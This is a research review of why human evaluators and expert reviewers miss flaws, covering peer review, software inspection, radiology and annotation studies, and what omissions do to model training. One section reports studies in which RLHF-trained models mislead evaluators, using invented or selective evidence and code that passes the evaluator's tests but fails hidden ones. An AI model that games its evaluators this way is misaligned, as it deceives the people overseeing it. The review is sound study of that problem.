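| Visual reasoning | 65%, 75%, 80% | 16.7, 16.0, 15.0 | 3.9, 4.2, 4.3 |
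| Civil service exam | 70%, 84%, 86% | 16.3, 15.5, 12.6 | 3.8, 4.0, 4.0 |

Accuracy rose at each level, usually without the work taking more time. Wen and colleagues added another level in two tasks, and accuracy rose again, from 61% to 67% in English reading and from 91% to 94% in mathematics.

Much of the improvement comes from having more people work on each question. Wen and colleagues found that critiques of critiques were only 0 to 4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among first-level critiques that took similar total effort. Each task had 64 questions, so the difference was fewer than three questions.

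Reviewers were 3 to 9 points more accurate than a simple vote among the answers they saw. They may have noticed something the critiques left out, or only recognised which critique had the better argument. The accuracy scores don't distinguish between the two.

The instructions also gave participants little reason to write complete critiques, since they were supposed to focus on errors that affected the final answer and could leave out minor ones. In one of the paper's examples of a high-quality critique of critiques, the reviewer only agrees with both critiques and repeats their shared reason. Wen and colleagues scored the answers against an answer key, which shows who was right about the question but not which flaws each critique omitted.

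A better test would look at cases where both critiques reached the wrong answer, because a reviewer could then succeed only by finding something new. Wen and colleagues report that two small models, Gemma2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, reached the right answer in only 4.8% and 1.6% of such cases. People might do better, but the human reviewers' high overall accuracy doesn't show that they would.

Reviewers' confidence was also an unreliable sign that they had found what was missing. In another experiment, people reviewed answers and critiques by Qwen models. On one English test, their accuracy fell from 67% to 64% when they moved up a level, while their average confidence stayed at 3.8 out of 5.

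## Planted errors given to expert reviewers of papers and code

Planted errors can reveal problems that a second annotator would also miss, and medical journals have used them in several large experiments. A journal's editors ask other researchers to report a paper's problems and recommend whether to accept it. These reports resemble critiques of a model's answer, but specialists write them, so a lack of general expertise explains fewer of their omissions.

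### How many planted errors peer reviewers found

The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, ran one such experiment in the 1990s. Fiona Godlee, who worked at the journal, and two colleagues added eight errors to a paper the *BMJ* was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. According to *Peer review*, an editorial in the same journal (Smith, 1997), 221 people responded, and the median reviewer found two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. If every reviewer had an independent 25% chance of noticing each error, only about one in 65,000 would find all eight, so it isn't surprising that no review was complete.

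Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, describe a later trial at the *BMJ* in which they put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers. All three papers described randomised controlled trials, which assign people to groups by chance. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that they found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. These rates are close to the 27% detection rate for planted flaws in the summary experiment, but the similarity is partly luck, since whoever plants the errors decides how hard they are to find.

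Some reviewers did much better than others. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If the reviewers had been equally good and had noticed errors independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Even so, a review that mentioned all nine errors would have been more than three standard deviations above the average.

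The error that reviewers found most often in all three papers was biased randomisation, meaning that the assignment to groups wasn't fair. This undermines the whole trial, because a difference in results could reflect a difference between the groups. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers reported this error, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't reject them. The 2008 analysis warns editors not to rely on reviewers to catch major errors, particularly those concerning the study's context.

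Many reviewers reached the right verdict while missing most of the major errors. The researchers considered rejection the most appropriate recommendation for papers this poor, and 76% of the reviewers who had received no training recommended rejecting the second paper. But on average, this group found only 2.13 of the paper's nine major errors. Their reports would have been good enough for an editor who needed a decision, but an author who used a typical one to fix the paper would have left about seven major errors in it.

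Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper. This can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who didn't reject the papers also missed errors. They found fewer than the reviewers who did, and most of them failed to report the biased randomisation.

Reviewers also seem to search some papers harder than others. Emerson and colleagues sent out two versions of a fabricated manuscript, one reporting a positive result and one reporting no effect. Reviewers found more errors in the no-effect version and scored the methods higher in the positive version, although the methods sections were identical. So some reviewers of the positive version could probably have found more errors than they did.

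### What training changed

The *BMJ* trial mainly tested whether training helps. After everyone had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want from reviewers and how to appraise a randomised trial. A second group received a self-taught package based on the same materials, and a third received no training. The researchers sent out the second paper two to three months after the training and the third paper about six months later.

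| Result | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper (out of 9) | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in the third paper (out of 9) | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Rated quality of the second review (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

Trained reviewers found almost one more major error in the second paper than untrained reviewers did, but they still missed about two thirds. By the third paper the gap had narrowed, and it was no longer statistically significant after adjustments for baseline performance and multiple tests.

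All three groups found more errors in the third paper than in the second, and the untrained group improved most. The third paper may have been easier, or untrained reviewers may have learned from practice. Weaker reviewers also tended to drop out. Those who reviewed only the first paper found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

Training had a more lasting effect on verdicts. For the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Checking whether trained annotators give bad answers low ratings could therefore show a clear improvement even if their critiques were still very incomplete.

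Other trials give little reason to expect more from short training. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) combined four trials with 616 reviewers, including the one at the *BMJ*. The others tested workshops, mentoring by a senior reviewer, and feedback on how editors had rated each review. Together, the measures had no clear effect on the quality of reviews, although the estimate was imprecise. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

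Evidence conflicts on whether longer training improves reviews. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research in which extended training in epidemiology and statistics was associated with better reviews. But in a 2007 study of 2,856 reviews by 308 reviewers, described on the physicians' blog KevinMD (2013), experience, academic rank and formal training in these subjects didn't significantly predict better reviews. Both findings concern quality ratings, so neither shows whether reviewers with more training write more complete reviews.

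### Checklists and assigned roles in software inspections

Software engineers have tested a different remedy, which is to give reviewers more specific instructions. Adam Porter and Lawrence Votta compared three ways of inspecting a requirements specification, a document that describes what a program has to do:

- Reviewers in the unguided condition received a list of fault types and had to work out for themselves how to find them.
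- Reviewers with a checklist also received detailed questions, such as whether the document clearly defined all the interfaces. Everyone on a team had the same questions.
- Reviewers with a "scenario" followed a set of procedures for finding one class of faults, and their teammates followed different procedures for other classes.

The first participants were 48 graduate students in computer science. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers. In both groups, reviewers given scenarios found a larger share of the faults than the others, while reviewers given checklists did no better than unguided ones.

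Porter and Votta had expected this because reviewers who are all responsible for everything tend to check some of the same things and miss the same things. Scenarios reduce the overlap and also give reviewers a method for finding errors. With a checklist, a reviewer knows to consider interfaces but still has to work out how to check whether one is missing.

Many annotation projects resemble the first two conditions. In the translation studies and the Scarecrow experiment, for example, everyone had to look for every error type on the same list. Such a list helps researchers sort the errors people find, but Porter and Votta's results suggest that adding more detailed questions to it wouldn't help people find many more errors.

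The experiment with professionals was small. The 18 developers worked in six teams of three, and each team inspected two documents, so each method had only four team inspections. Teams that started with scenarios had to use them again in the second round, because having learned them could influence how they used the other methods. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether these teams were simply better. The results from students and professionals agree, which makes the ranking of the methods more credible than the professional results alone would.

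The faults were natural, not planted. Porter and Votta found 42 in a specification for a water level monitor and 26 in one for a car's cruise control. The detection rates count only the faults they found, so they leave out any they missed. The specifications were also shorter than industrial ones and written mostly in a formal notation that few companies used.

The members of each team inspected a document individually, then met to combine their findings. In the meetings, teams found some new faults but also failed to report some that a member had already found, and the gains and losses cancelled out. Merging annotators' separate lists may therefore work as well as a discussion, provided that whoever merges them keeps the valid points.

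Two studies with 421 manuscripts at medical journals tested emails that reminded reviewers to check the items on reporting checklists, which list what a paper should say about its methods. Cochrane concludes that the emails probably made little or no difference to how completely the papers reported these items. The studies measured what appeared in the papers, so they are only indirect evidence about what reviewers noticed.

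### When readers look for contradictions and still miss them

Telling people to look for a particular kind of error can help only if they follow the instruction and know what to check. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 readers to examine the tables and figures of a published heart study for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that couldn't both be true. The heart study contained at least 39. Readers missed 95.3% of them on average, and 62% of readers found none.

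Many of the discrepancies were indisputable but took a calculation to notice. For example, one table reported that 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a certain condition. Each patient is 0.5% of the group, so 18.1% is impossible. Elsewhere, a measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the table gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7.

Half the readers were medical students, so the group was less expert than the *BMJ*'s reviewers, and readers spent a median of only 20 minutes. But even readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. Readers who spent longer or had more publications tended to find more, but both correlations were weak (0.22 for time and 0.13 for publications).

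Many readers apparently didn't follow the instruction. When Cole and colleagues later asked them what they had been doing, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both main tables. Many had been reading for the study's conclusions or comparing the treatment groups. The results fit these reports. If all readers had been equally likely to notice any given discrepancy, and had noticed them independently, at most about 15% would have found none. The misses were therefore concentrated in certain readers. The best reader found 26 discrepancies.

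The 95.3% omission rate is not specific to severe flaws, because Cole and colleagues couldn't agree on how to rank the discrepancies by seriousness. They tried to make the test fair by leaving out problems that didn't strictly fit their definition or that required specialist knowledge of statistical software. They found 37 discrepancies through prolonged analysis, and the readers found two more that they had missed.

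People found it much easier to judge the discrepancies than to spot them. After seeing annotated versions of the tables and figures, 49% of the readers who gave an opinion said the paper's conclusion was incorrect, and 22% seemed to think it was correct. The translators who reviewed a colleague's marks also found it much easier to judge problems than to spot them.

People may therefore miss a flaw even when they are told to look for that kind of flaw. The scenarios in the software experiment gave reviewers a procedure, while the readers of the heart study had only a definition of what to find. An annotator told to "check the numbers" could likewise read every number without recalculating any. An instruction to recompute every percentage from its group size would make the check harder to skip.

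### Which results apply to annotators

The detection rates from the *BMJ* trial don't transfer directly to critiques of model answers. The reviewers were unpaid, the papers were much longer than most model answers, and each contained far more major errors than a reviewer would normally see. A reviewer who had reported three of them might have thought that was enough and stopped. An annotator can't miss an answer's only severe flaw for that reason, so the trial probably overstates how often people miss such flaws.

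Being unpaid doesn't seem to have made the reviewers hurry. They spent an average of just under two hours on a review, about twice as long as the median of fifty minutes in the CriticGPT experiment, though they had much more to read. They knew the papers were part of a study, which could have made them more careful or less. Only 48% of the eligible reviewers agreed to take part. If the rest were less motivated, an ordinary group of reviewers would have found even fewer errors.

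The papers covered medical records and communication, and most reviewers weren't specialists in either. Schroter and colleagues chose these topics because they are relevant to every area of health care, so reviewers could judge the methods without specialist knowledge. The trial is therefore a better guide to how well people spot general faults in reasoning and design than to how well they review work in their own speciality.

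Some reviewers also searched the literature and found that the papers came from published articles. A few assumed that the papers were therefore good, while others realised that someone had altered them and looked harder for errors. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the whole paper, as *Annals of Emergency Medicine* did in 1998 when it sent a fictitious manuscript to 203 reviewers. A similar problem arises if annotators recognise a test item, since they may read it more carefully than their ordinary work.

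The origin of the errors also limits the comparison. People planted the *BMJ*'s errors in papers that were otherwise good enough to publish, so an error could clash with the text around it. A model may repeat the same mistake throughout its output, which leaves no contradiction to notice. But models also make blunders that a competent researcher wouldn't, and experts may spot those more easily.

The evidence that experts often leave out severe flaws still applies to annotators, because it doesn't depend on the exact rates. The *BMJ*'s reviewers were experts and read carefully, but they missed most of the major errors, and a day of training helped only a little. Shorter texts and better pay may help, but the annotators in the CriticGPT experiment had both and still left out serious bugs.

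Assigned roles are the most promising of these methods for annotators, although they would have to suit the task. For a long report, one annotator could trace each factual claim to its source, another could recalculate every figure, and a third could compare the answer with each part of the request. Porter and Votta derived their scenarios from the checklist, so the scenarios covered only the kinds of faults the researchers had thought of beforehand. Someone would therefore still need to read the whole answer for problems that fall outside the assigned roles.

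## Experiments on why evaluators overlook flaws

Even experts missed most of the errors planted in experiments, but those experiments don't show which features of a text or task make people miss errors. To find out, researchers change one feature and keep the rest as similar as they can. Most have asked people for verdicts, such as whether an answer is correct, instead of written critiques. A wrong verdict shows that someone missed or misjudged a fatal flaw, but people can reach the right verdict without being able to list every flaw.

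### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether people find fewer errors in confident-sounding answers. The researchers had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to vary how assertive or complex the answers were. Crowd workers then gave each answer yes-or-no marks for seven types of error, but didn't write critiques. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves.

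| Style of answer | Marked factually wrong by crowd workers | Marked factually wrong by the researchers | First rate as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowd workers marked factual errors in half as many assertive answers as ordinary ones, although the researchers found slightly more errors in the assertive answers. The answers' complexity made little difference.

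The last column is only a rough guide to how many errors the workers caught. If the researchers checked equal numbers of each style, they checked about 60 answers per style, so their rates have standard errors of around five percentage points. Cautious answers were also shorter and contained fewer claims to check. In the study's first experiment, Hosking and colleagues combined several workers' marks by taking the most common one. If they did the same here, the table leaves out errors that only a minority of workers noticed.

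The workers could look facts up online, but they probably didn't often. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. Someone checking two answers for seven types of error in that time may well use tone as a shortcut. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise found that people evaluating model answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

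Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, looked at length more directly. They asked 24 professionals to judge whether 15 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 to reasoning questions were correct. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could spot the mismatch. The estimated chance of recognising a wrong answer was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. But with only seven wrong answers across three lengths, differences between the questions may explain this pattern. The more reliable finding is that people often accepted a wrong conclusion even when the answer was at most 150 words long. Participants also wrote short explanations, but these results are based only on their verdicts.

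### Answers trained to win approval

As Saunders and colleagues warned, training can teach a model to make mistakes that people overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by asking people to judge answers from models before and after RLHF. (This is a different team from the one that studied critiques of critiques.)

In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Participants gave a confidence level and a reason, not a full critique. The table shows how often they thought a wrong answer was probably right.

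| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely changed how often the models were right. In the reading task, people accepted more than half of the trained models' wrong answers, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin.

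Participants put at least as much effort into evaluating the trained model's outputs as the other model's. Readers used the full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. However, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read, so readers had to rely on the model's argument more than an annotator with enough time would.

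The trained models' mistakes were also harder to see. In the reading task, the untrained model sometimes argued for both answers, while the trained one argued consistently for its choice and backed it with invented or selective evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so people relied more on tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, and its clear structure made the error easy to find.

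Training a model to produce answers that evaluators accept makes its remaining mistakes harder for them to notice. Suppose that half of a model's wrong answers have visible flaws, which evaluators notice 90% of the time, and half have hidden flaws, which they notice 30% of the time. An evaluator who reviews 100 wrong answers will reject 60 and accept 40, of which 5 have visible flaws and 35 have hidden ones. If the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the accepted ones, its future mistakes will look more like these 40. A second evaluator with the same ability would catch only 15 of the 40, or 38%, because most of them have the kind of flaw that both evaluators tend to miss. Adding more evaluators from the same pool would therefore help less than it did before the training.

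The choice of reward matters. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being right instead, people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll doubt that the results apply to ordinary RLHF. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given no passage. The reading model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. After they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model in one of the reading settings, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the human evaluation.

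A second version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that such cuts are common in training software and that real evaluators often don't have time to check a long source either. The critics also found that the code had shortened some of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task.

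The dispute is mainly about how often normal training makes models misleading. The human results still show that the same people, with the same time limit, can miss many more errors when the answers change. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds some evidence that RLHF can make models more misleading. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, but in a test about products for sale, the model also made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to mislead. These results don't show how many flaws evaluators missed.

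### Stopping after the first flaw

Radiologists have known for decades that a person who finds one abnormality in an image becomes less likely to find another. They call this satisfaction of search, because the original explanation was that people are satisfied with the first find and stop looking. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews research that reports the same effect in laboratory tasks, such as looking for two letter Ts.

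In one such experiment, *Great expectations*, two groups received slightly different instructions before searching images. When an image contained two targets, one group found both 56% of the time and the other 53%. These figures alone don't show that finding the first target made the second harder to find, because people who noticed each target independently 75% of the time would also find both 56% of the time. To measure the effect, researchers have to compare how often people find a second target with how often they find the same kind of target when it appears alone.

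Even that comparison can be misleading. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that the usual calculation is biased. When they corrected it, the effect was no longer significant in two of their own datasets. A bias can arise even when finding one target has no effect on finding the other. Suppose people find an easy target 90% of the time and a hard one 50% of the time, whether or not they have found the other. They find at least one in 95% of images and both in 45%, so after finding one, they find the other only 47% of the time. This is much lower than the 70% average for single targets because the target left to find is usually the hard one.

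Researchers also disagree about whether people stop searching early. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, work by the radiology researcher Kevin Berbaum and colleagues showed that they don't. But in *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) report evidence that people do stop early when they search for faint faces hidden in pictures of natural scenes.

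This research may not apply to critiques, because reading an argument is very different from scanning an image. If annotators stop early, asking them to continue after the first severe flaw should help. If they keep reading but are distracted by the first flaw, having them read the answer separately for each type of flaw may work better. Researchers could test directly whether an obvious flaw makes annotators miss a subtle one by giving some annotators an answer with one subtle severe flaw and others the same answer with an obvious flaw added, then comparing how many critiques in each group mention the subtle flaw.

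Some annotation projects tell annotators to stop early. For the dataset in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023), annotators went through a model's reasoning step by step and skipped the remaining steps once they found a mistake. This saves money and suits a project that needs only the location of the first error. But anyone who reuses the labels as critiques can expect them to omit every later mistake that doesn't follow from the first.

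### Flaws that rarely appear

People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with simulated baggage screening in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. One explanation is that people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compares searches in which targets appeared 10% and 50% of the time, and attributes the misses mainly to mind wandering.

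Experts have the same problem. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. They missed a much smaller share of the cancers than radiologists had missed during routine work.

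*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment with people who label data for AI systems. When targets were more common, they missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms. In one part of the study, where 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them. Combining more judgements usually reduced errors, but it didn't reduce the miss rate there.

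We would expect this from a majority vote. If each person independently misses a target 60% of the time, a majority of five people will miss it 68% of the time. A project that keeps only the flaws that most annotators report could therefore produce a less complete list than a single annotator would. Keeping every valid flaw that anyone reports avoids this.

The labellers gave judgements and didn't write critiques, so applying the effect to critiques is still an inference. If it does apply, annotators will miss a larger share of severe flaws as models improve, and unnoticed severe flaws will decline more slowly than severe flaws overall. Suppose severe flaws become fifty times rarer, falling from half of all answers to one in a hundred, and the miss rate rises fourfold, as it did in the baggage task. The share of answers with an unnoticed severe flaw would then fall by a factor of only 12.5.

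Experiments may also underestimate how much people miss in everyday work. A third of the summaries in OpenAI's summary experiment had a planted severe flaw, and every program in the main CriticGPT comparisons had a known bug. Annotators who review mostly good answers might miss more of the flaws, unless natural flaws are easy enough to see to offset their rarity.

Making people more alert is difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods tested earlier for reducing misses, including making people respond more slowly and having them work in pairs. The only one that helped was adding short periods with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. An annotation project could copy this by occasionally giving annotators a batch of answers with known severe flaws and showing them what they missed,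 but they might then write more nitpicks and report more hallucinated problems.

### Content that should be there but isn't

An answer about a medicine can leave out a dangerous interaction and still contain no false statement for a reader to check. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* cites broad evidence that people tend to judge by the information they have and ignore what is missing. For example, shoppers should be less confident in their opinion of a product when they know only a few facts about it. The paper also notes that prompting people to consider missing information can help.

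This should make missing content especially hard to critique. The summary experiment weakly supports that, because complaints about missing content increased more than any other kind when annotators had help.

A more direct comparison found no such difference. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that the researchers had altered. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The AI judges tested in the 2026 paper, however, missed omissions in particular. Similarly, Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), and the seven that no AI system caught were all deletions.

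The physicians' results don't rule out a difference for other annotators. Doctors know what a message to a patient should include, so they may notice a gap that a layperson wouldn't. Some may also have approved messages without checking them, and so missed both kinds of error equally often. Comparing people with and without a list of required content would show whether missing content is hard to notice because people don't know what to expect. Annotators could also write the list themselves before reading the model's answer, so that they don't judge it only by what it contains.

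### Flaws that people don't see, can't explain or don't write down

A critique can leave out a flaw because the annotator didn't see it, because they sensed a problem but couldn't explain it, or because they understood the problem but didn't write it down. The critique looks the same in all three cases, but stricter instructions would mainly help with the third.

The best-supported explanation is that people don't see the flaws. In the reading task, Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence after the model's training. One evaluator justified accepting an answer supported by invented figures by writing "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", which someone who had noticed the problem would be unlikely to write. People with the right knowledge can miss flaws too. The translators found many new errors when they reread their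 own work. Lack of knowledge probably explains some misses as well, since advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners in the experiment with coding agents.

The evidence that people notice flaws they can't explain is weaker. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that the model had written for a different request. Workers rated it below the answer next to it over 97% of the time. They also marked such answers as irrelevant more often, so they could identify the real flaw when it was on a list. But they were also more likely to mark them as factually wrong or self-contradictory, though being off topic doesn't make an answer either of these. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression influenced the other marks. In a free-form critique, an annotator with only a vague bad impression might report a problem that doesn't exist and leave out the real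 one.

Ratings offer some evidence that people notice flaws they don't write down. One HelpSteer3 annotator rated the answer about tourism marriage below perfect but mentioned only its strengths. The annotator must have had some reservation, but we can't tell whether they were unable to explain it or didn't think it was worth mentioning. The short code reviews in the CriticGPT experiment also didn't mention some bugs, and we don't know how many of those the annotators had noticed.

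Radiology reports have the same ambiguity. *Analysis of “visible in retrospect” to monitor false-negative findings in radiological reports* searched reports on 135,251 examinations and identified 962 findings that earlier reports had left out but that radiologists could later see in the old images. It excluded cases where the first radiologist had mentioned a finding but misinterpreted it. A finding's absence from the earlier report doesn't show whether the first radiologist overlooked it or saw it and considered it unimportant.

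People can also see a real flaw and decide that it isn't one. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system read mammograms first and radiologists read them second. The radiologists missed 45 cancers, including 13 that they dismissed after the AI had correctly marked them. They had AI help, but an unaided annotator can also notice a suspicious passage and wrongly conclude that it is fine.

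To find out whether annotators missed a flaw, couldn't explain it or chose not to report it, researchers could ask them to highlight anything suspicious as they read, then write the critique, and finally say which flaws they agree with from a list of known ones. If an annotator accepts a flaw at the end but never highlighted it, they probably didn't see it. If they highlighted the passage but described the wrong problem, they probably couldn't explain what was wrong. If they highlighted a flaw and left it out of the critique, but then explained it correctly without help, they most likely chose not to report it. The highlights have to come first, because people who have just seen a flaw described may wrongly remember having noticed it.

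## What omissions do to revision, training and scoring

When a critique omits a flaw, whether the annotator overlooked it or chose not to report it, a model that uses the critique to revise the answer may leave the flaw in. If the annotator also rates the answer, the rating will be too high, as it was for many of the summaries that unaided annotators reviewed. A model that learns to write critiques from this one will learn to omit similar flaws. If researchers use the critique as a reference for scoring others, a better critique can lose marks for mentioning the flaw.

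### Flaws that survive the revision

An omitted flaw is most likely to survive when the editor has to follow the critique closely. The people who edited answers for HelpSteer3 worked under such a rule, and some automated tests use one too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026; not the team that built Shepherd) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write new answers from model-written critiques. They instructed Gemini to correct a factual or mathematical error only if the critique pointed it out. The rule makes sense in a test, because a capable editor would otherwise fix flaws the critique missed and hide the differences between critiques. In ordinary use, a freer editor would catch some omitted flaws but might also damage correct parts of the answer.

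A small flaw survived revision in one of the video captions from Cen and colleagues. The draft said that a diver bent his legs, and it ended by praising "his athletic form and the precision of his dive". The expert's critique corrected the description of his legs, described how he turned in mid-air, and added that he appears underwater at the end. It didn't mention the praise, although the project's rules exclude subjective impressions. The revised caption includes all the corrections but still praises his form.

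More complete critiques seem to produce better revisions. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 revise each of their 100 flawed answers twice, using a different model-written critique each time. People and GPT-4 then compared the revisions. The better revision usually came from the critique with the higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall. F1 was a more reliable guide than either measure alone, so coverage mattered as well as accuracy. The researchers left out human critiques because differences in writing style could have misled the judges, so the experiment doesn't show how much people's omissions worsen revisions.

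Tang and colleagues judge a critique by the revision that follows it. In their RealCritic test, a model receives a question and a solution, then writes a critique and a corrected solution. The critique counts as good if the corrected answer is right. Older tests checked only whether the critique gave the right verdict on the solution, which a low-quality critique can also do. When people reviewed critiques from one of these older tests, they found that 14.6% were of high quality despite a wrong verdict, so the test had undervalued them.

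A revision can reach the right answer even when the critique was incomplete. Suppose a solution contains an arithmetic slip in its second step and misapplies a theorem in its fifth. A critique that mentions only the slip can pass if the model redoes every later step and happens to apply the theorem correctly. The model could also ignore the old solution and start again, which Tang and colleagues tried to prevent with instructions and a later check. The method also needs questions with one definite answer, so it can't show whether a critique of a long report missed something.

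### How one missed flaw spreads through training data

A flaw that survives revision can do more damage if the revised answer becomes training data. Cen and colleagues collected about 20,000 sets of a draft, a critique and a revised caption. They kept 5,000 for testing and turned the rest into several kinds of training example. Suppose the expert in the diving example had also overlooked the mistake about the diver's legs. The same mistake would then have entered the training data in several places:

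| Task the model learns | Target in the training data | Effect of the missed mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Write a caption | The revised caption | The model learns to describe straight legs as bent |
| Judge a caption | "Yes, it is accurate" for the revised caption | The model learns to approve the mistake |
| Criticise a caption | The expert's critique of the draft | The model learns not to mention the legs |
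| Judge a critique | "Yes" when a critique says the revised caption needs no edits | The model learns that there is nothing to report |
| Revise a caption | The revised caption | The model learns to leave the mistake in |

Missed mistakes do less harm to comparisons between a draft and its revision. The mistake is in both versions, so the revision is still the better caption and the label is still right, though the model learns nothing about the diver's legs from the comparison. The label is less reliable when annotators compare two answers written separately, as they usually do for RLHF. If only one of those answers has a hidden severe flaw, an annotator who misses it may prefer the worse answer, and the reward model will learn from a reversed label.

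### What happened when researchers removed points from critiques

Cen and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on how omissions affect training. They used language models to make three damaged versions of the experts' critiques. One left out a correction, another contained a false point, and the third described what was wrong but not how to fix it. They trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba that can process video, on the different versions.

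Each copy took three tests. The first compared its captions with the experts' finished captions using BLEU-4, a measure of how many sequences of up to four words two texts share. The second measured how often it scored the finished caption above the draft, which guessing would get right half the time. The third also used BLEU-4, to compare its critiques with the experts'. The table gives the scores and, in brackets, their difference from the scores of the copy trained on the experts' final critiques.

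| Critiques used in training | Writing captions | Choosing the better caption | Writing critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' critiques, after review | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Experts' critiques, before review | 14.8 (−3.4) | 73.1% (−16.7) | 35.7 (−6.0) |
| Fixes removed | 13.4 (−4.8) | 67.2% (−22.6) | 32.9 (−8.8) |
| One point left out | 12.5 (−5.7) | 56.6% (−33.2) | 28.7 (−13.0) |
| One false point | 12.1 (−6.1) | 47.1% (−42.7) | 21.9 (−19.8) |
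| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the video | 12.7 (−5.5) | 62.0% (−27.8) | 26.2 (−15.5) |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video | 10.9 (−7.3) | 44.5% (−45.3) | 21.1 (−20.6) |
| None (training on captions only) | 12.0 (−6.2) | 50.9% (−38.9) | 5.5 (−36.2) |

Omissions reduced performance less than false points did in all three tests, but still substantially. The drop from omissions was 93% of the drop from false points in writing captions, 78% in choosing the better caption and 66% in writing critiques. Training on incomplete critiques produced captions only slightly better than training on captions alone (12.5 against 12.0), so leaving out one point per critique removed nearly all of the extra training data's benefit to caption writing.

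The comparison between omissions and false points is imperfect because some of the omissions introduced a false statement. When a critique contained only one point, the language model replaced it with a statement that the caption was accurate and needed no edits. This makes the omission condition harsher than deletion alone would. The replacement is realistic in one way, since an annotator who misses every flaw also passes the answer as flawless, but it means that the result combines partial omissions with complete ones.

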